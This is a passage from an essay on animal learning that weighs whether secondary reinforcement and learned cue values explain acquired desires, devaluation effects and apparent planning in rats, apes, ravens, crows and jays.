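The sound in these experiments prompted pressing but did not reinforce it, so the result may not apply to cues that reinforce an action. Lingawi and colleagues also found that a cue still steered rats towards the lever for its own food when they were full. *Outcome devaluation by specific satiety disrupts sensory-specific Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer*, a paper by another group, reports instead that feeding animals their fill of a food disrupts this effect. Estes's cue for water had some effect on hungry rats, which suggests that a cue can remain partly effective when the animal has a different need.

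Researchers could repeat Parkinson's experiment with rats that are completely full. They would first have to let the rats eat the food while full, because rats don't automatically know that food is less enjoyable then. Rigoli describes an experiment by Bernard Balleine in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for food, and some then ate their fill. When pressing no longer brought food, the full rats pressed as much as the hungry ones. Once pressing brought food again, the full rats found that they didn't want it and stopped pressing after a few trials.

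A more basic problem is that the cue's value may be out of date. Parkinson's rats learned that the sugar made them ill, but the cue was absent when they learned this. Under the chaining rule, the cue's stored value changes only when the rat meets the cue again, so at the start of the test it should be the same as before the illness. The rule therefore predicts that the rats will press, without assuming that they have any new desire.

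If the rules of chess changed so that the first player to lose all their pieces won, a player who had learned to score positions at a glance would still score the old strong positions highly. In a fast game, they would probably keep choosing those positions for a while. It would be odd to conclude from this that the player wanted those positions for themselves.

Rigoli could reply that the rat may not be like the chess player, who has a separate aim, winning, and would drop the old scores on noticing the mistake. Parkinson's experiment doesn't show that the rat has a further aim that would lead it to correct the cue's value. If a desire is intrinsic whenever the animal would keep it without wanting anything further, the rat's desire for the cue seems intrinsic, at least during the test.

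But the cue does lose value when food stops following it, as it did for Skinner's rats when the dispenser was empty. This is what we would expect if its value were an estimate of future food. It doesn't refute Rigoli, because people can also lose intrinsic desires through experience, and he points out that extinguished responses often return in a new place or after a delay. So neither devaluation nor extinction can show whether the cue is wanted for itself or its value is an estimate of future food that needs updating. Following the cue with the spoiled sugar would not help much either. The cue should then become less attractive on both views, because an animal can also come to dislike something it used to want for itself.

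A better test would examine why the rat presses. If seeing the light is part of the rat's reward function, the rat should press because it expects the light. Alternatively, the light may have strengthened pressing each time it followed a press, in which case the rat need not think about the light at all. An experimenter could pair a light and a tone with food, then train a rat to press a lever for the light and pull a chain for the tone. Next, the experimenter would remove the lever and chain, show the light many times without food, and then return the lever and chain with neither cue connected. The rat should now prefer the chain if it had been pressing to get the light, but have no preference if the light had only strengthened pressing.

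Williams, Ploog and Bell ran something close to this test with pigeons trained on three-link chains. Devaluing one chain's final cue did not make the pigeons stop pecking in its first link any sooner, which is some evidence against the idea that they pecked to reach a cue they wanted. But the cue was two steps away and all the pecking was dying out. Rats that have only just learned to press for a cue might behave differently.

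The answer may also depend on how much training the animals have had. Rigoli notes that long training often makes an action that earns food less sensitive to devaluation, and he suggests that cues might follow the same pattern, though nobody has tested this. If they do, a rat that has had a light paired with food twenty times might want the light for the food it predicts, and lose interest when the food is devalued, while a rat that has had five hundred pairings might keep working for the light.

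Even for actions, the pattern is irregular. Iguchi and colleagues (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, found that rats pressed less for a devalued food after eight days of training, but not after two days or sixteen. For second-order cues, *Cortical Contributions to Higher-Order Conditioning* reports that long experience with the first cue makes animals less likely to link the second cue to it and more likely to link the second cue directly to a response. That would make the second cue harder to devalue, but it would be a reason to consider a habit before a new desire for the cue.

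## How acquired desires can produce new means to an end

An animal that has come to want something because of what usually follows it may use old actions for new purposes. In *Human Minds*, the philosopher David Papineau argues that this lets animals find new means to their ends without planning. He was looking for something that only human minds can do, but for each candidate he proposed, he found an animal that could do it.

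### The apple tree and the predator

Papineau imagines a primate that shakes apple trees when it is hungry, and throws any apples within reach when a predator threatens it. If a predator appears when there are no apples on the ground, shaking a tree would give the primate something to throw. But the primate doesn't do it, because nothing makes it shake trees when it is threatened.

In a sense the primate has all the information it needs. Its habit of shaking reflects the fact that shaking produces apples, and its habit of throwing reflects the fact that throwing apples drives predators away. But it holds each fact only as a tendency to act in certain circumstances, so it can't combine the two. Papineau thinks this is true whether the primate inherited the tendencies or acquired them through instrumental conditioning.

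Pavlovian conditioning helps a little to explain how animals come to use new means to an end. A dog that has heard a bell before its meals will go to the feeding place when it hears the bell, though neither it nor its ancestors ever gained anything by going there at the sound of a bell. But the dog is using an old means of getting food in a new circumstance, while the primate has to use shaking for an end that shaking has never served.

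Papineau's solution, in a footnote, is that the primate acquires a desire for apples. When the primate is hungry, having apples regularly comes just before eating, so having apples becomes a secondary reinforcer. In Papineau's terms, hunger now makes the primate want apples. Getting apples reinforces shaking, so the primate comes to shake trees whenever it wants apples. If having apples has also helped it drive off predators, the sight of a predator may make it want apples too. That desire then triggers shaking, although the primate has never escaped a predator by shaking a tree.

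An acquired desire of this kind also reduces how much an animal has to learn. Suppose apples serve three needs and the animal can get them in four ways. Learning every combination separately would take 3 × 4 = 12 links between needs and actions. If each need triggers a desire for apples, and that desire triggers each action, 3 + 4 = 7 links are enough. Any new way of getting apples then serves all three needs.

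The solution works only if hunger and threat trigger the same desire. If hunger makes the primate want the taste of apple and a predator makes it want something to throw, the two habits remain unconnected. Papineau avoids this by treating the desire as one for "apples to hand", but a real animal might acquire a narrower desire.

### Thirsty rats and sugar solution

An experiment that Anthony Dickinson and G. R. Dawson published in 1988 has the same structure. *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst* (Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson, 1992) describes it. Hungry rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain. One action earned dry food pellets and the other a sugar solution, and the pairing varied from rat to rat. The experimenters later made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and counted their lever presses without giving them any food or drink.

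Rats that had previously consumed both sugar solution and pellets while thirsty pressed the lever more if it had earned them the solution than if it had earned them pellets. For rats without that experience, what the lever had earned made no difference. Papineau describes the rats as choosing between the lever and the chain, but Dickinson and Dawson tested only the lever and compared rats with different training. This does not affect his argument, because every rat had earned both foods in the same box.

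In what Dickinson and Dawson called "incentive learning", an animal learns how good something is in a particular state, such as thirst, by consuming it in that state. The next time the animal is in that state, how hard it works for the thing depends on the value it learned.

Lopez and colleagues tested the idea with 24 rats and two drinks, a sugar solution flavoured with quinine and a lemon-flavoured solution of another carbohydrate. Before training, each rat drank one solution on days when it was thirsty and the other on days when it had unlimited water. The rats then learned, while thirsty, to earn one drink with the lever and the other with the chain. By the end of training, they performed each action about six times a minute. The experimenters then gave them unlimited water and tested both actions without reward. The rats performed the action less often if it had earned the drink they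 had previously been given when they weren't thirsty.

Similar results hold for other needs. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues confirmed Balleine's earlier finding that rats work less for a food when full only if they have already eaten it while full. Lopez and colleagues cite a 1979 experiment in which rats learned to avoid a heat lamp in a hot room. The rats went on avoiding it in a cold room, where the heat should have been welcome, unless they had already felt the lamp in the cold.

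### A belief and a desire, or two dispositions

The rats in Dickinson and Dawson's experiment must have learned that one action produced sugar solution in particular. A single stored value for each action cannot explain the results. Both actions had earned food when the rats were hungry, so both should have had a high value. Drinking sugar solution elsewhere could not have changed those values, because under the chaining rule an action's value changes only when the animal performs it.

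Dickinson concluded that the animals combined a belief with a desire. In training they learned that a certain action produces sugar solution. Later they learned that sugar solution is good when they are thirsty, and they inferred what to do. He thought they must hold this knowledge in something like a sentence, because only then could they combine it with other knowledge.

Papineau agrees that the rats make an inference but thinks two dispositions are enough for it. In training, sugar solution came before relief from hunger, so the rats acquired a desire for the solution. Satisfying this desire reinforced the action that produced the solution, and the rats became disposed to perform that action whenever they wanted sugar solution. Drinking the solution while thirsty then disposed them to want it when thirsty. Together, the two dispositions make a thirsty rat perform the action, in the same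 way that the threatened primate comes to shake the tree.

However, this explanation has a gap. During training, hunger would have made the rats want sugar solution and pellets at the same time. If each reward strengthened the link between the action and every desire the rat then had, both actions would end up linked to both desires, and thirst would not favour either. For the explanation to work, pellets must strengthen only the link between the action that produced them and the desire for pellets. Papineau accepts that the rats remember which action led to sugar solution, but ordinary reinforcement doesn't explain how the links stay separate.

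Once that record is added, his account can be written as a simple calculation:

strength of action = how reliably it produces the outcome × how much the animal now wants the outcome

Suppose both actions are fully reliable and hungry rats want both foods with a strength of 1. After trying both while thirsty, they might want sugar solution with a strength of 1 and pellets with a strength of 0.2, so the actions that produce them would also have strengths of 1 and 0.2. Rats that have not tried the foods while thirsty still want both with a strength of 1, so thirst doesn't change what they do.

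Someone in a kitchen would work out the value of opening a fridge in the same way, from the value of the chocolate inside. So on Papineau's account, rats plan, though only one step ahead, and he and Dickinson disagree mostly about how rats store the information.

The two accounts make different predictions about outcomes that were worthless during training. Suppose a rat presses two levers that release different faint smells, and it doesn't care about either smell. The experimenter then pairs one smell with food somewhere else. On Dickinson's account, the rat has formed beliefs about the levers, so it should now prefer the one that produced this smell. On Papineau's account, it should have no preference, because neither smell satisfied a desire and so neither reinforced pressing. Blodgett found that rats learned about a maze before there was any food in it, which is some evidence for Dickinson's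 view, although exploring a maze may be rewarding in itself.

### Whether this is still secondary reinforcement

Unlike the noise of a food dispenser, sugar solution is a primary reinforcer for a hungry rat. It never appeared in the final test, so it could not have reinforced anything then. Secondary reinforcement could at most explain how the rats acquired the desire and how the desire became linked to the action.

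Even food has to acquire some of its value through experience, though. In *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, Burton and Balleine (2022) describe young rats that ate too little the first time they went without food, and ate more with experience. In another study they cite, food-deprived rat pups looked for food only if they had eaten while hungry before, and the same was true of water and thirst. On this view, the taste of sugar gains its value from the nourishment that follows. That is close to what Papineau means by an acquired desire, and it blurs the line between primary and secondary reinforcers.

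But cues can affect behaviour without incentive learning. According to *Motivational control of goal directed action*, a cue's influence depends on what the animal currently needs, even if the animal has never had the reward while in that state of need. A cue for a drink can therefore affect a thirsty rat that has never had that drink while thirsty, although the drink's value as a goal changes only once the rat has consumed it in that state.

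A 1991 experiment by Balleine and Dickinson shows both processes in the same animals. Savanah writes in *Can Rats Reason?* that a holiday in Sicily inspired it. Dickinson ate watermelon for the first time and then became ill from drinking too much red wine. A few days later, thirsty again, he went back to the market for more watermelon, and did not discover that it now disgusted him until he tasted it.

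In the experiment, rats pressed a lever for sugar solution in a single session. Immediately afterwards, some received an injection that made them ill. The others received it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar. Half of each group then drank sugar solution again and half drank water. In a test without rewards, the immediately injected rats that had tasted the sugar again pressed 62 times. Those that had drunk only water pressed 130 times, about as often as the two groups with the delayed injection (120 and 132 times). Like Dickinson on his way to the market, the immediately injected rats that drank only water seem not to have known that they no longer liked the sugar.

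The rats' visits to the food tray followed a different pattern from their lever presses. The two groups that had become ill at once made fewer visits (61 and 53) than the other two (110 and 148). Savanah takes this as a sign that ordinary association explains much of the behaviour. Association may explain the tray visits, but the difference between the two patterns makes it harder to explain the lever presses in the same way. If one learned value controlled both, the rats that had drunk only water should have pressed the lever less as well as visiting the tray less.

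Burton and Balleine use "reinforcement" only for feedback that strengthens the link between a stimulus and a response, and "reward" for feedback that strengthens the link between an action and its outcome. In their terms, the rats' preference for the sugar action depends on reward. Papineau uses "secondary reinforcement" more broadly, for any process by which an animal comes to want what precedes something it already wants. This is reasonable, but it means that experiments showing that a click can reinforce a lever press are not enough to show that an animal can do what the thirsty rats did.

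### Learning a means by watching

Papineau (2001) proposed in *The Evolution of means-End Cognition; Why Animals Cannot Think* that an animal can combine only actions it has performed and results it has experienced, whereas people can also learn a new means by watching.

Papineau illustrates the limit with a story about monkeys at a research station in Puerto Rico. Their trainers sometimes put coconuts in the camp fire, where they burst open and the monkeys could eat the flesh. The monkeys apparently never learned to put coconuts in the fire themselves. Papineau heard the story third-hand and doesn't offer it as evidence, but the theory explains it well. A monkey that only watches hasn't put anything in the fire, so the food cannot reinforce that action. Pavlovian conditioning might make the monkey salivate when a trainer puts a coconut in the fire, but it would not make the monkey fetch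 one.

In *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, Godfrey-Smith (2018) gives a similar example, in which an animal sees the wind shake a branch and fruit fall. An animal that learns only by association may come to expect fruit when it is windy, while one that understands causes could shake the branch itself. He describes a 2014 experiment that gave New Caledonian crows and two-year-old children a comparable problem using a puzzle box. The children solved it and the crows didn't, although the crows did learn to repeat actions that brought them food. Because crows are good at many other problems, their failure gives some support to Papineau's limit, though it doesn't show that no animal can solve this kind of problem.

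Papineau suggests that people overcame the limit by adding empathy to a tendency to copy. A hungry person who sees someone else eat feels a faint version of the same satisfaction. Seeing the action has already inclined the hungry person to copy it, and the satisfaction reinforces that inclination.

He then describes two experiments with Japanese quail that count against his claim that only people can learn in this way. Akins and Zentall (1998) trained some birds to peck a treadle and others to step on it, and let other quail watch. The observers copied the action only if they had seen it rewarded with food. Dorrance and Zentall (2001) found that the observers also had to be hungry while they watched. Being hungry later, when they could use the treadle themselves, was not enough, which would be surprising if the birds simply stored the fact that pecking brings food.

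Empathy would explain it, since a bird that isn't hungry would get no satisfaction from seeing another one eat. But hungry birds may also just pay more attention to food. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes suggested a third explanation to Papineau. Quail normally eat in company, so the sight of another quail eating has often accompanied a bird's own meals and may have become a secondary reinforcer. If so, quail can learn by watching with only a tendency to copy and an acquired liking for the sight of others eating.

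Papineau leaves readers to design experiments that would decide between these explanations. One experiment could use quail that have always eaten alone, which should learn by watching if the empathy explanation is right but not if Heyes's is. A difficulty for both explanations is that the observer has not yet pecked or stepped on anything when it sees the food, so both must assume that reinforcement can strengthen a mere inclination to act. If it can, Papineau needs another reason why the monkeys could not learn about the coconuts, such as that they don't copy people.

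He also concludes that if seeing another animal get food by some action doesn't lead an observer to try it, planning by merely imagining the scene should be even less effective. This is plausible if the animal imagines watching another animal, but less so if it imagines performing the action itself, because that might engage the same tendencies as really acting.

### Wanting a means and wanting a sign

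Whether this counts as reasoning about means depends on how much reasoning requires. On a common philosophical view, an agent reasons from an end to a means when it pursues something that has no value in itself because it recognises that this will help bring about something else. Papineau's primate doesn't clearly do this, since it shakes the tree because it wants apples and need not be thinking about what the apples will do to the predator. Papineau still calls this an inference, because the primate's two tendencies combine as the premises of an argument would.

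Savanah requires much more, namely conscious reasoning with concepts. One objection Savanah makes to Balleine and Dickinson is that a rat would not have pressed the lever 62 times if it had reasoned that the lever produces something sickening. This objection is weak because the rats had earned water with the lever before they ever earned sugar, so they had another reason to press. *Two kinds of purposive action* more usefully distinguishes actions that only use information from actions done for reasons. Infants, dogs and rats all fit their actions to a purpose, which both kinds of action involve. The thirsty rats certainly used information, but it is much harder to establish whether they also acted for a reason.

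People can also want one thing for the sake of another without thinking it a means to the other. *On Giving Yourself a Sign* (Dealy, 2024) gives the example of Tom, who has sent a text asking Judy whether she likes him and badly wants to receive the answer "Yes". He wants it as a sign that she already likes him, not for its own sake or as a way to make her like him. Philosophers call this a signatory desire. Dealy argues that a person can even have a reason to produce such a sign if it would keep its meaning, though this reason is weaker than one that comes from what the person wants for its own sake. Usually a sign that someone produces on purpose means nothing, as when a job applicant fakes an encouraging email to themselves.

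The noise of a food dispenser is a sign of food and doesn't cause it. Skinner's rats, which pressed a lever that made an empty dispenser click, were in much the same position as the applicant, except that they couldn't know at first that the sign was worthless. Apples, by contrast, help to drive away a predator. Papineau writes that animals come to desire "precursors or means" to what they already want. Conditioning can make either attractive because both come before the reward, but a precursor may be only a sign of the reward, while a means helps to bring it about. An acquired desire therefore leads an animal to useful new actions only if what it has come to desire helps to produce the reward.

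### Money, virtue and the sea

The idea that people come to want a means for its own sake is much older than the experiments. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill argued that people ultimately desire only happiness. He answered the objection that they also desire virtue and money by arguing that desires for such things can become part of happiness. Money is worth only what it will buy, but people associate it so strongly with those things that they come to want it for itself, often more than they want to spend it. Mill thought people come to love power, fame and virtue in the same way, though he added that the love of money can make someone harmful to others, while the love of virtue makes them beneficial to others.

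This resembles secondary reinforcement because the two ideas share a history, which Godfrey-Smith traces from Hume's theory of the association of ideas through Mill and his father, James, to Pavlov. But Mill was relying on everyday observation, and a miser might hoard money simply because he is afraid of becoming poor.

In 1937 the American psychologist Gordon Allport made the stronger claim that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but can become independent of them. He called this the functional autonomy of motives. In one of his examples, a sailor first goes to sea to earn a living and comes to love it. Years later he is a rich banker and still longs for the sea. Allport's claim requires this longing to last indefinitely without the original reward, but secondary reinforcers in the laboratory generally fade without it.

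Papineau's argument doesn't require this kind of independence. He says that an animal comes to want a landmark on the way to its food "in itself", but that the landmark will stop attracting it if food no longer follows. The thirsty rats likewise wanted sugar solution because of what it had done for them when they were thirsty. An acquired desire can connect an old action to a new end if it lasts until the animal acts, even if the animal would stop wanting the thing once it served no end.

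The reward theory of desire, which the philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder defend, leaves open which acquired desires are intrinsic, as do the experiments on devalued food. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* explains that, on this theory, an intrinsic desire is a state of a system that learns from reward. For example, Louis is learning to dance with Ella, who smiles when he moves correctly. If the thought of her smile directly makes a learning signal more likely, and that signal strengthens the step he has just taken, then he wants her smile for itself. A click that predicts food also produces a learning signal, so whether the rat wants the click for itself depends on what "directly" means. It does on a loose reading, but not on a stricter one that excludes signals that depend on a prediction of something else.

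If Papineau's primate had a more independent desire for apples, and wanted them even when it was neither hungry nor threatened, it might collect them at quiet times and have them ready when a predator came. An observer could easily mistake this for foresight, and apes that save tools for later may also be acting on such a desire rather than planning ahead.

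## Can learned cue values explain planning in apes and ravens?

Several experiments have given apes or birds the chance to save a tool that they can use only later. Psychologists call this a spoon test, after an Estonian folktale about a girl who dreams of a party where she can't eat the dessert because she has no spoon. The next night she takes a spoon to bed. An ape that keeps a tool overnight may be planning ahead in the same way. But the tool may also have become attractive because using it has brought food, in which case the ape would take it without thinking about the next day.

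### Apes that kept a tool overnight

*Apes save tools for future use* (2006) reports experiments by Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call with bonobos and orangutans. *What can associative learning do for planning?* (Lind 2018) reconstructs the procedure to simulate it. An ape first had at least eleven practice trials in which it got food by pushing a tube into an apparatus. In the test it found the tube among three useless objects, but it couldn't reach the apparatus. It then had to go to a waiting room, and the experimenters cleared away whatever it had left behind. An hour later it could come back and use the apparatus if it had brought the tube.

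Three bonobos and three orangutans each did this sixteen times. They succeeded seven times on average, according to Science News' *Mental Leap*, though the best ape succeeded fifteen times and the worst only twice. An ape that picked one of the four objects at random would take the tube in four trials out of sixteen, and would get the food less often because it also had to carry the tube out and back.

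The best bonobo, Kuno, and the best orangutan, Dokana, then faced a fourteen-hour delay. Live Science's *In the Tool Shed, Apes Plan Ahead* reports that in about a dozen trials, Kuno returned with the right tool eight times and Dokana seven. In a third experiment, the useful tool was a hook for reaching a bottle. The apes succeeded even though they couldn't see the apparatus when they chose a tool.

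Mulcahy and Call knew that the apes might only have learned that having the tool goes with getting food, so they ran a fourth experiment with new apes. These apes got food if they brought the hook back, but they didn't have to use it. If having the hook was all that mattered, they should have kept bringing it. They brought it in only about two trials out of sixteen, and two of the four apes never did. Mulcahy and Call concluded that the apes in the earlier experiments had been planning.

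Daniel Povinelli, who studies ape cognition, was not convinced, telling Science News that the apes had practised with the tube but not with the other objects, which "might as well be books of Shakespeare". He also noted that most of the apes didn't bring the tube back consistently until about halfway through the experiment, as he would expect if they were learning an association. Hiding the apparatus in the third experiment doesn't rule this out, because a hook that has become attractive should stay attractive when the apparatus is out of view.

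Dokana once came back with the wrong tool and reshaped it until it worked. This suggests she understood something about what the tool had to do. But she reshaped it after the delay, so it isn't evidence that she had been thinking ahead.

### Ravens with a stone and a bottle cap

Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, tested five hand-raised adult ravens. The ravens learned to drop a stone into a box to get food, and to trade a token (a bottle cap) with a person for food. They could also learn that some other objects were useless. Ravens don't habitually use tools in the wild, and nobody has seen them barter there, so neither skill is likely to be inherited.

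In the first experiment, the ravens chose from a tray that held three useless objects and either the stone or the token. They could use the stone or token fifteen minutes later, in another place. Another experiment extended the delay to seventeen hours. In two more, the tray also held a piece of dog kibble, which the birds could eat at once but liked less than the food they could get with the stone or token. The table lists the experiments in the order the ravens did them.

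| Delay | Kibble on the tray | Chance level | Chose the stone | Chose the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | No | 25% | 89% | 99% |
| 15 minutes | Yes | 20% | 74% | 73% |
| 17 hours | No | 25% | 94% | 100% |
| None | Yes | 20% | 100% | 100% |

The ravens usually went on to use what they had chosen. In the overnight experiment, they chose and used the stone in 89% of trials and the token in 96%. When the tray held kibble but no stone or token, they always took the kibble.

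Kabadayi and Osvath give two main reasons for thinking that the birds planned. One is that the ravens chose correctly from the start. The five ravens had eight first trials between them, counting stone and token separately, and they took the useful object in all eight. They can't have learned this from earlier tests, but they could have learned it during practice, when the stone and the token had brought food and the other objects had not.

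The other reason is that the birds were more willing to give up the kibble when they didn't have to wait. Kabadayi and Osvath argue that if the stone had only an "intrinsic value", the ravens should have chosen it equally often whatever the delay. This would follow if the stone's value were fixed, but learned values change with experience, and the experiment without a delay came last, after dozens of rewarded trials. The birds had also just walked past the box or the person, which may have prompted them to take the object that went with it.

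### A simulation without foresight

Lind used the chaining model. During training, a raven takes the token, meets a person, gives the token and gets food. Value passes back from the food to the sight of the person, then to the token and the act of taking it. When the raven later sees the token on a tray, it picks it up because that action has a high stored value, and it doesn't have to expect anyone to turn up.

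Lind gave the good food a value of 6 and the kibble a value of 2. Every action started with a value of 1, and the learning rate was 0.2. If a bird makes no mistakes in practice and we ignore the small cost that Lind attached to each action, eight practice trials with the stone raise the value of taking it to about 3.1, and 35 trials with the token raise the value of taking it almost to 6. Five tries with a useless object lower the value of taking it to about 0.3. A bird with these values will usually take the token instead of the kibble, which looks like self-control.

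This account can also accommodate the long delays. A raven that has learned to trade tokens still values them the next day, so a seventeen-hour delay is little harder for it than a fifteen-minute one. This kind of restraint also seems fairly common. Lind points out that sunfish, shore crabs and great tits pass up small prey when they have learned to expect larger prey. Enquist and colleagues add that natural selection may have made waiting easier to learn for some species than for others, since waiting often helps a cheetah that has spotted its prey but seldom helps a toad.

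Lind ran the simulation with 500 artificial animals, and it reproduced the main patterns in both studies. The animals chose the useful object more often than chance. The simulated apes improved while they worked with the tube, then did worse when they had to switch to the hook. The simulated ravens did better than the apes because they had more practice and had also learned that the other objects were useless. The ravens chose the useful object less often when there was kibble on the tray, and almost always when there was no delay.

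When Lind removed the learned value of cues from the model, the simulated animals didn't learn to choose the useful object, and the simulated ravens took the kibble more and more often. Taking a stone never brings food directly, so without learned cue values nothing reinforced taking one. In the simulation, therefore, secondary reinforcement accounted for the apparent planning.

The model did not match the ravens' behaviour exactly. It underestimated how often they would choose the stone. In the token trials with kibble, it predicted that they would hardly ever take the kibble, but they took it in about 27% of trials. Lind counts the ravens' restraint as a success for the model, which is fair because the model predicted the general direction, but it greatly overestimated the extent of that restraint.

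The biggest mismatch was in Mulcahy and Call's fourth experiment, where the apes brought the hook back much less often than the model predicted. Lind suggests that the connection between picking up the hook and getting food may have been hard to learn because of the long gap between them, when the apes didn't use the hook. He also notes that a larger penalty for carrying the hook would bring the model closer to the result. Both explanations are plausible, but he proposed them after seeing the result, so this experiment remains the ape study's best evidence for planning.

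Lind chose the food values and the learning rate himself, though he kept the same learning settings in all the simulations. He also assumed that the animals already knew how to hold objects and move between rooms. The model therefore explains why an ape picks up the tube, but it does much less to explain why the ape still has it when it returns the next morning. Perhaps an ape holds on to things it values, but the simulation didn't test this.

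Lind concludes that researchers cannot rule out learned values as a complete explanation of the two studies, which is a weaker claim than saying that apes and ravens don't plan.

### The argument over the ravens

The psychologist Robert Hampton took a similar view in *Parallel overinterpretation of behavior of apes and corvids* (2019), writing that the raven study "does not demonstrate planning in ravens" and asking for experiments that explicitly test other explanations. This criticism is fair, because only one object on the tray had ever brought the ravens the better food. A raven would have chosen that object whether it was planning or just taking whatever had brought the best food before.

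Osvath and Kabadayi (2018) answer an earlier critique by Jonathan Redshaw, Alex Taylor and Thomas Suddendorf (2017) in *Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly*. They define flexible planning as "making decisions about futures outside one's current sensory scope", in areas where the animal has no inborn tendency to do so. Lind replies that the chaining model meets this definition. The simulated raven takes a token and later gets food that it couldn't see when it chose.

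The two sides are therefore partly arguing about different things. Osvath and Kabadayi define planning by what an animal achieves, and by that standard the ravens planned. Their critics want to know how the birds did it. If planning means working through the expected consequences of an action, Lind's simulated ravens don't plan, since he says the model cannot imagine different outcomes. The 2017 experiments could not show whether real ravens plan in this sense.

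### When stored values are not enough

Lind recommends testing animals without rewards, so that they can't learn the right answer during the test. In most of the ape and raven experiments, though, correct choices brought food throughout the test. Rats have passed tests that avoid this problem, and the chaining model can't explain how.

Blodgett's rats learned about a maze before they found any food in it, which psychologists call latent learning. In 1930, Tolman and Charles Honzik ran a larger version of the experiment, using hungry rats in a maze with fourteen junctions. One group found food at the end every day and gradually made fewer wrong turns. A second group never found food and kept making many wrong turns. A third group found no food until the eleventh day. On the twelfth day, these rats made about as few wrong turns as the rats that had found food every day.

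Under the chaining rule, the first meal should have improved only the last choice in the maze. Value moves back one step per run, so it would have taken about fourteen runs to reach the first junction. A fading memory of the route could carry value back faster, but then the rats that had food from the start should also have learned the maze after a meal or two, but they took many days. The third group seems to have learned where each path led during those ten days, and to have used this knowledge once there was food to reach.

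Another possible explanation is that the rats found it slightly rewarding when the experimenters took them out of the maze at the end. The third group could then already have had a weak preference for the correct turns, and the food may have made them eager enough to act on it. In Hull's later theory, food had this kind of motivating effect.

Devaluation experiments are harder to explain with learned cue values. In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet, and gave them a second kind regardless of what they did. They then used illness to make some rats averse to the earned pellets and others averse to the free ones. When the rats could press the lever again but received no food, those averse to the earned pellets pressed less than the others.

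Stored values can't explain this difference. The rats had not pressed the lever since they became ill, so the value of pressing should still have been high in both groups. Pressing brought nothing to either group during the test, so its value should have fallen equally fast in both. General effects of illness can't explain it either, because both groups had been ill and both had eaten both kinds of pellet. The rats must have known that pressing produced one particular kind of pellet, and combined this with what they had since learned about that pellet. Dickinson and Dawson's thirsty rats combined knowledge in much the same way when they worked for sugar solution.

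Without the free pellets, a rat might have pressed less just because the box now reminded it of food that had made it ill. Since both kinds of pellet had arrived in the same box, only a link between the lever press and the kind of pellet it earned could make one group press less than the other.

But the rats didn't stop pressing altogether for food they no longer wanted, and Adams found in 1982 that devaluing the food reduced pressing after 100 rewarded presses but not after 500. So rats seem to use both stored values and knowledge of what their actions lead to, and to rely more on stored values as an action becomes routine. A raven that has traded a token dozens of times may well be acting on a stored value, even if it can also plan.

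These results make it unlikely that Lind's model fully explains how apes and ravens choose, since it leaves out rats' ability to think about what an action produces. But they don't show that an ape or raven looks seventeen hours ahead, because Adams and Dickinson's rats only had to think about the result of a lever press, which normally came at once.

### Crows choosing between useful tools

The most informative later experiment, reported in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues, 2020), used several tools that had all brought food. The research team included both supporters and critics of the earlier claims, and they registered their methods in advance. They cite a study of children that shows why such a test is necessary. After seeing a problem, the children had to choose between two objects that they valued highly, only one of which would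 solve it. Children under five chose at random, although they remembered the problem well. They could have passed an ordinary spoon test just by taking the more valuable object.

The crows learned to use a stick to get food from a tube, a stone to release food from a platform, and a hook to make a dispenser drop food. They then learned a routine with the tube. A crow saw food in the tube for a minute, then moved to another compartment. Five minutes later it could choose one of five objects, and ten minutes after that it could reach the tube. If the tube held meat, a favourite food of crows, the best choice was the stick. If the tube held only apple and meat was among the five objects, the best choice was to take the meat immediately. Nine crows started training, and four learned all the tasks.

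In the test, these four saw either the platform or the dispenser instead of the tube. They had to choose between a stone, a hook, a stick, a ball and a piece of apple. Choosing at random would give two correct answers in ten trials. A crow that took the tool with the best recent record would get none right, because it would always take the stick. Three of the crows chose correctly nine, seven and seven times, and the fourth, Saturn, three times. The birds might have learned to ignore the ball and the apple, but the three successful crows still did better than chance when these were left out of the calculation.

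This is strong evidence against the idea that crows store one value for each tool and take the tool with the highest value. But the crows may have had a separate value for each combination of tool and apparatus. They had already used the stone on the platform, so remembering the platform five minutes later might have prompted them to take the stone, as a light can prompt a rat to go to the food tray. They would need a good memory for this, but they wouldn't need to think about what would happen in ten minutes. Boeckle and colleagues consider this explanation unlikely but accept that they can't completely rule it out.

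Crows have also done well on problems that require using one tool to get another. *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, a 2019 study, looks separately at trials in which a crow picked up a tool and went straight to one apparatus without inspecting another, so it must have chosen the apparatus before it set off. Two crows chose correctly in 12 of 14 and 14 of 18 such trials. A crow named Saturn, probably the same bird that scored three out of ten in the planning test, got 20 out of 20 in a later round. So a bird may be able to think through the problem in front of it and still fail to prepare for a later one.

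Something similar may be true of apes. Tecwyn, Thorpe and Chappell (2013), in *A novel test of planning ability*, conclude that great apes can plan one step at a time but not before they start to act.

### Birds that store food

An ape that takes a tube presumably wants grapes both now and later. Osvath (2010), in *Great ape foresight is looking great*, discusses a stricter standard based on the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, which says that nonhuman animals cannot plan for a future need they do not currently have. Experimenters can test this in birds that store food by changing what the birds want between storing the food and recovering it.

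In one experiment, western scrub jays learned that they would get breakfast in one compartment but not in another. When they unexpectedly had the chance to store food in the evening, they stored more in the compartment where they had gone without breakfast. A preference for the place with the higher learned value can't explain this, since that should have been the compartment with breakfast. But being hungry in a place might make a jay inclined to hide food there, without any thought of the next morning. The 2025 review *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* adds that a similar experiment with Canada jays did not give the same result.

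The review also describes Eurasian jays that seemed to plan for a need that conflicted with what they wanted at the time. A bird that has just eaten its fill of one food normally prefers another, yet the jays could store the food they would want when they came back for it. This is closer to the stricter standard than anything in the ape or raven studies. But the jays could know what they would want later only if they had been through the routine before, so finding the right food earlier might have reinforced storing it.

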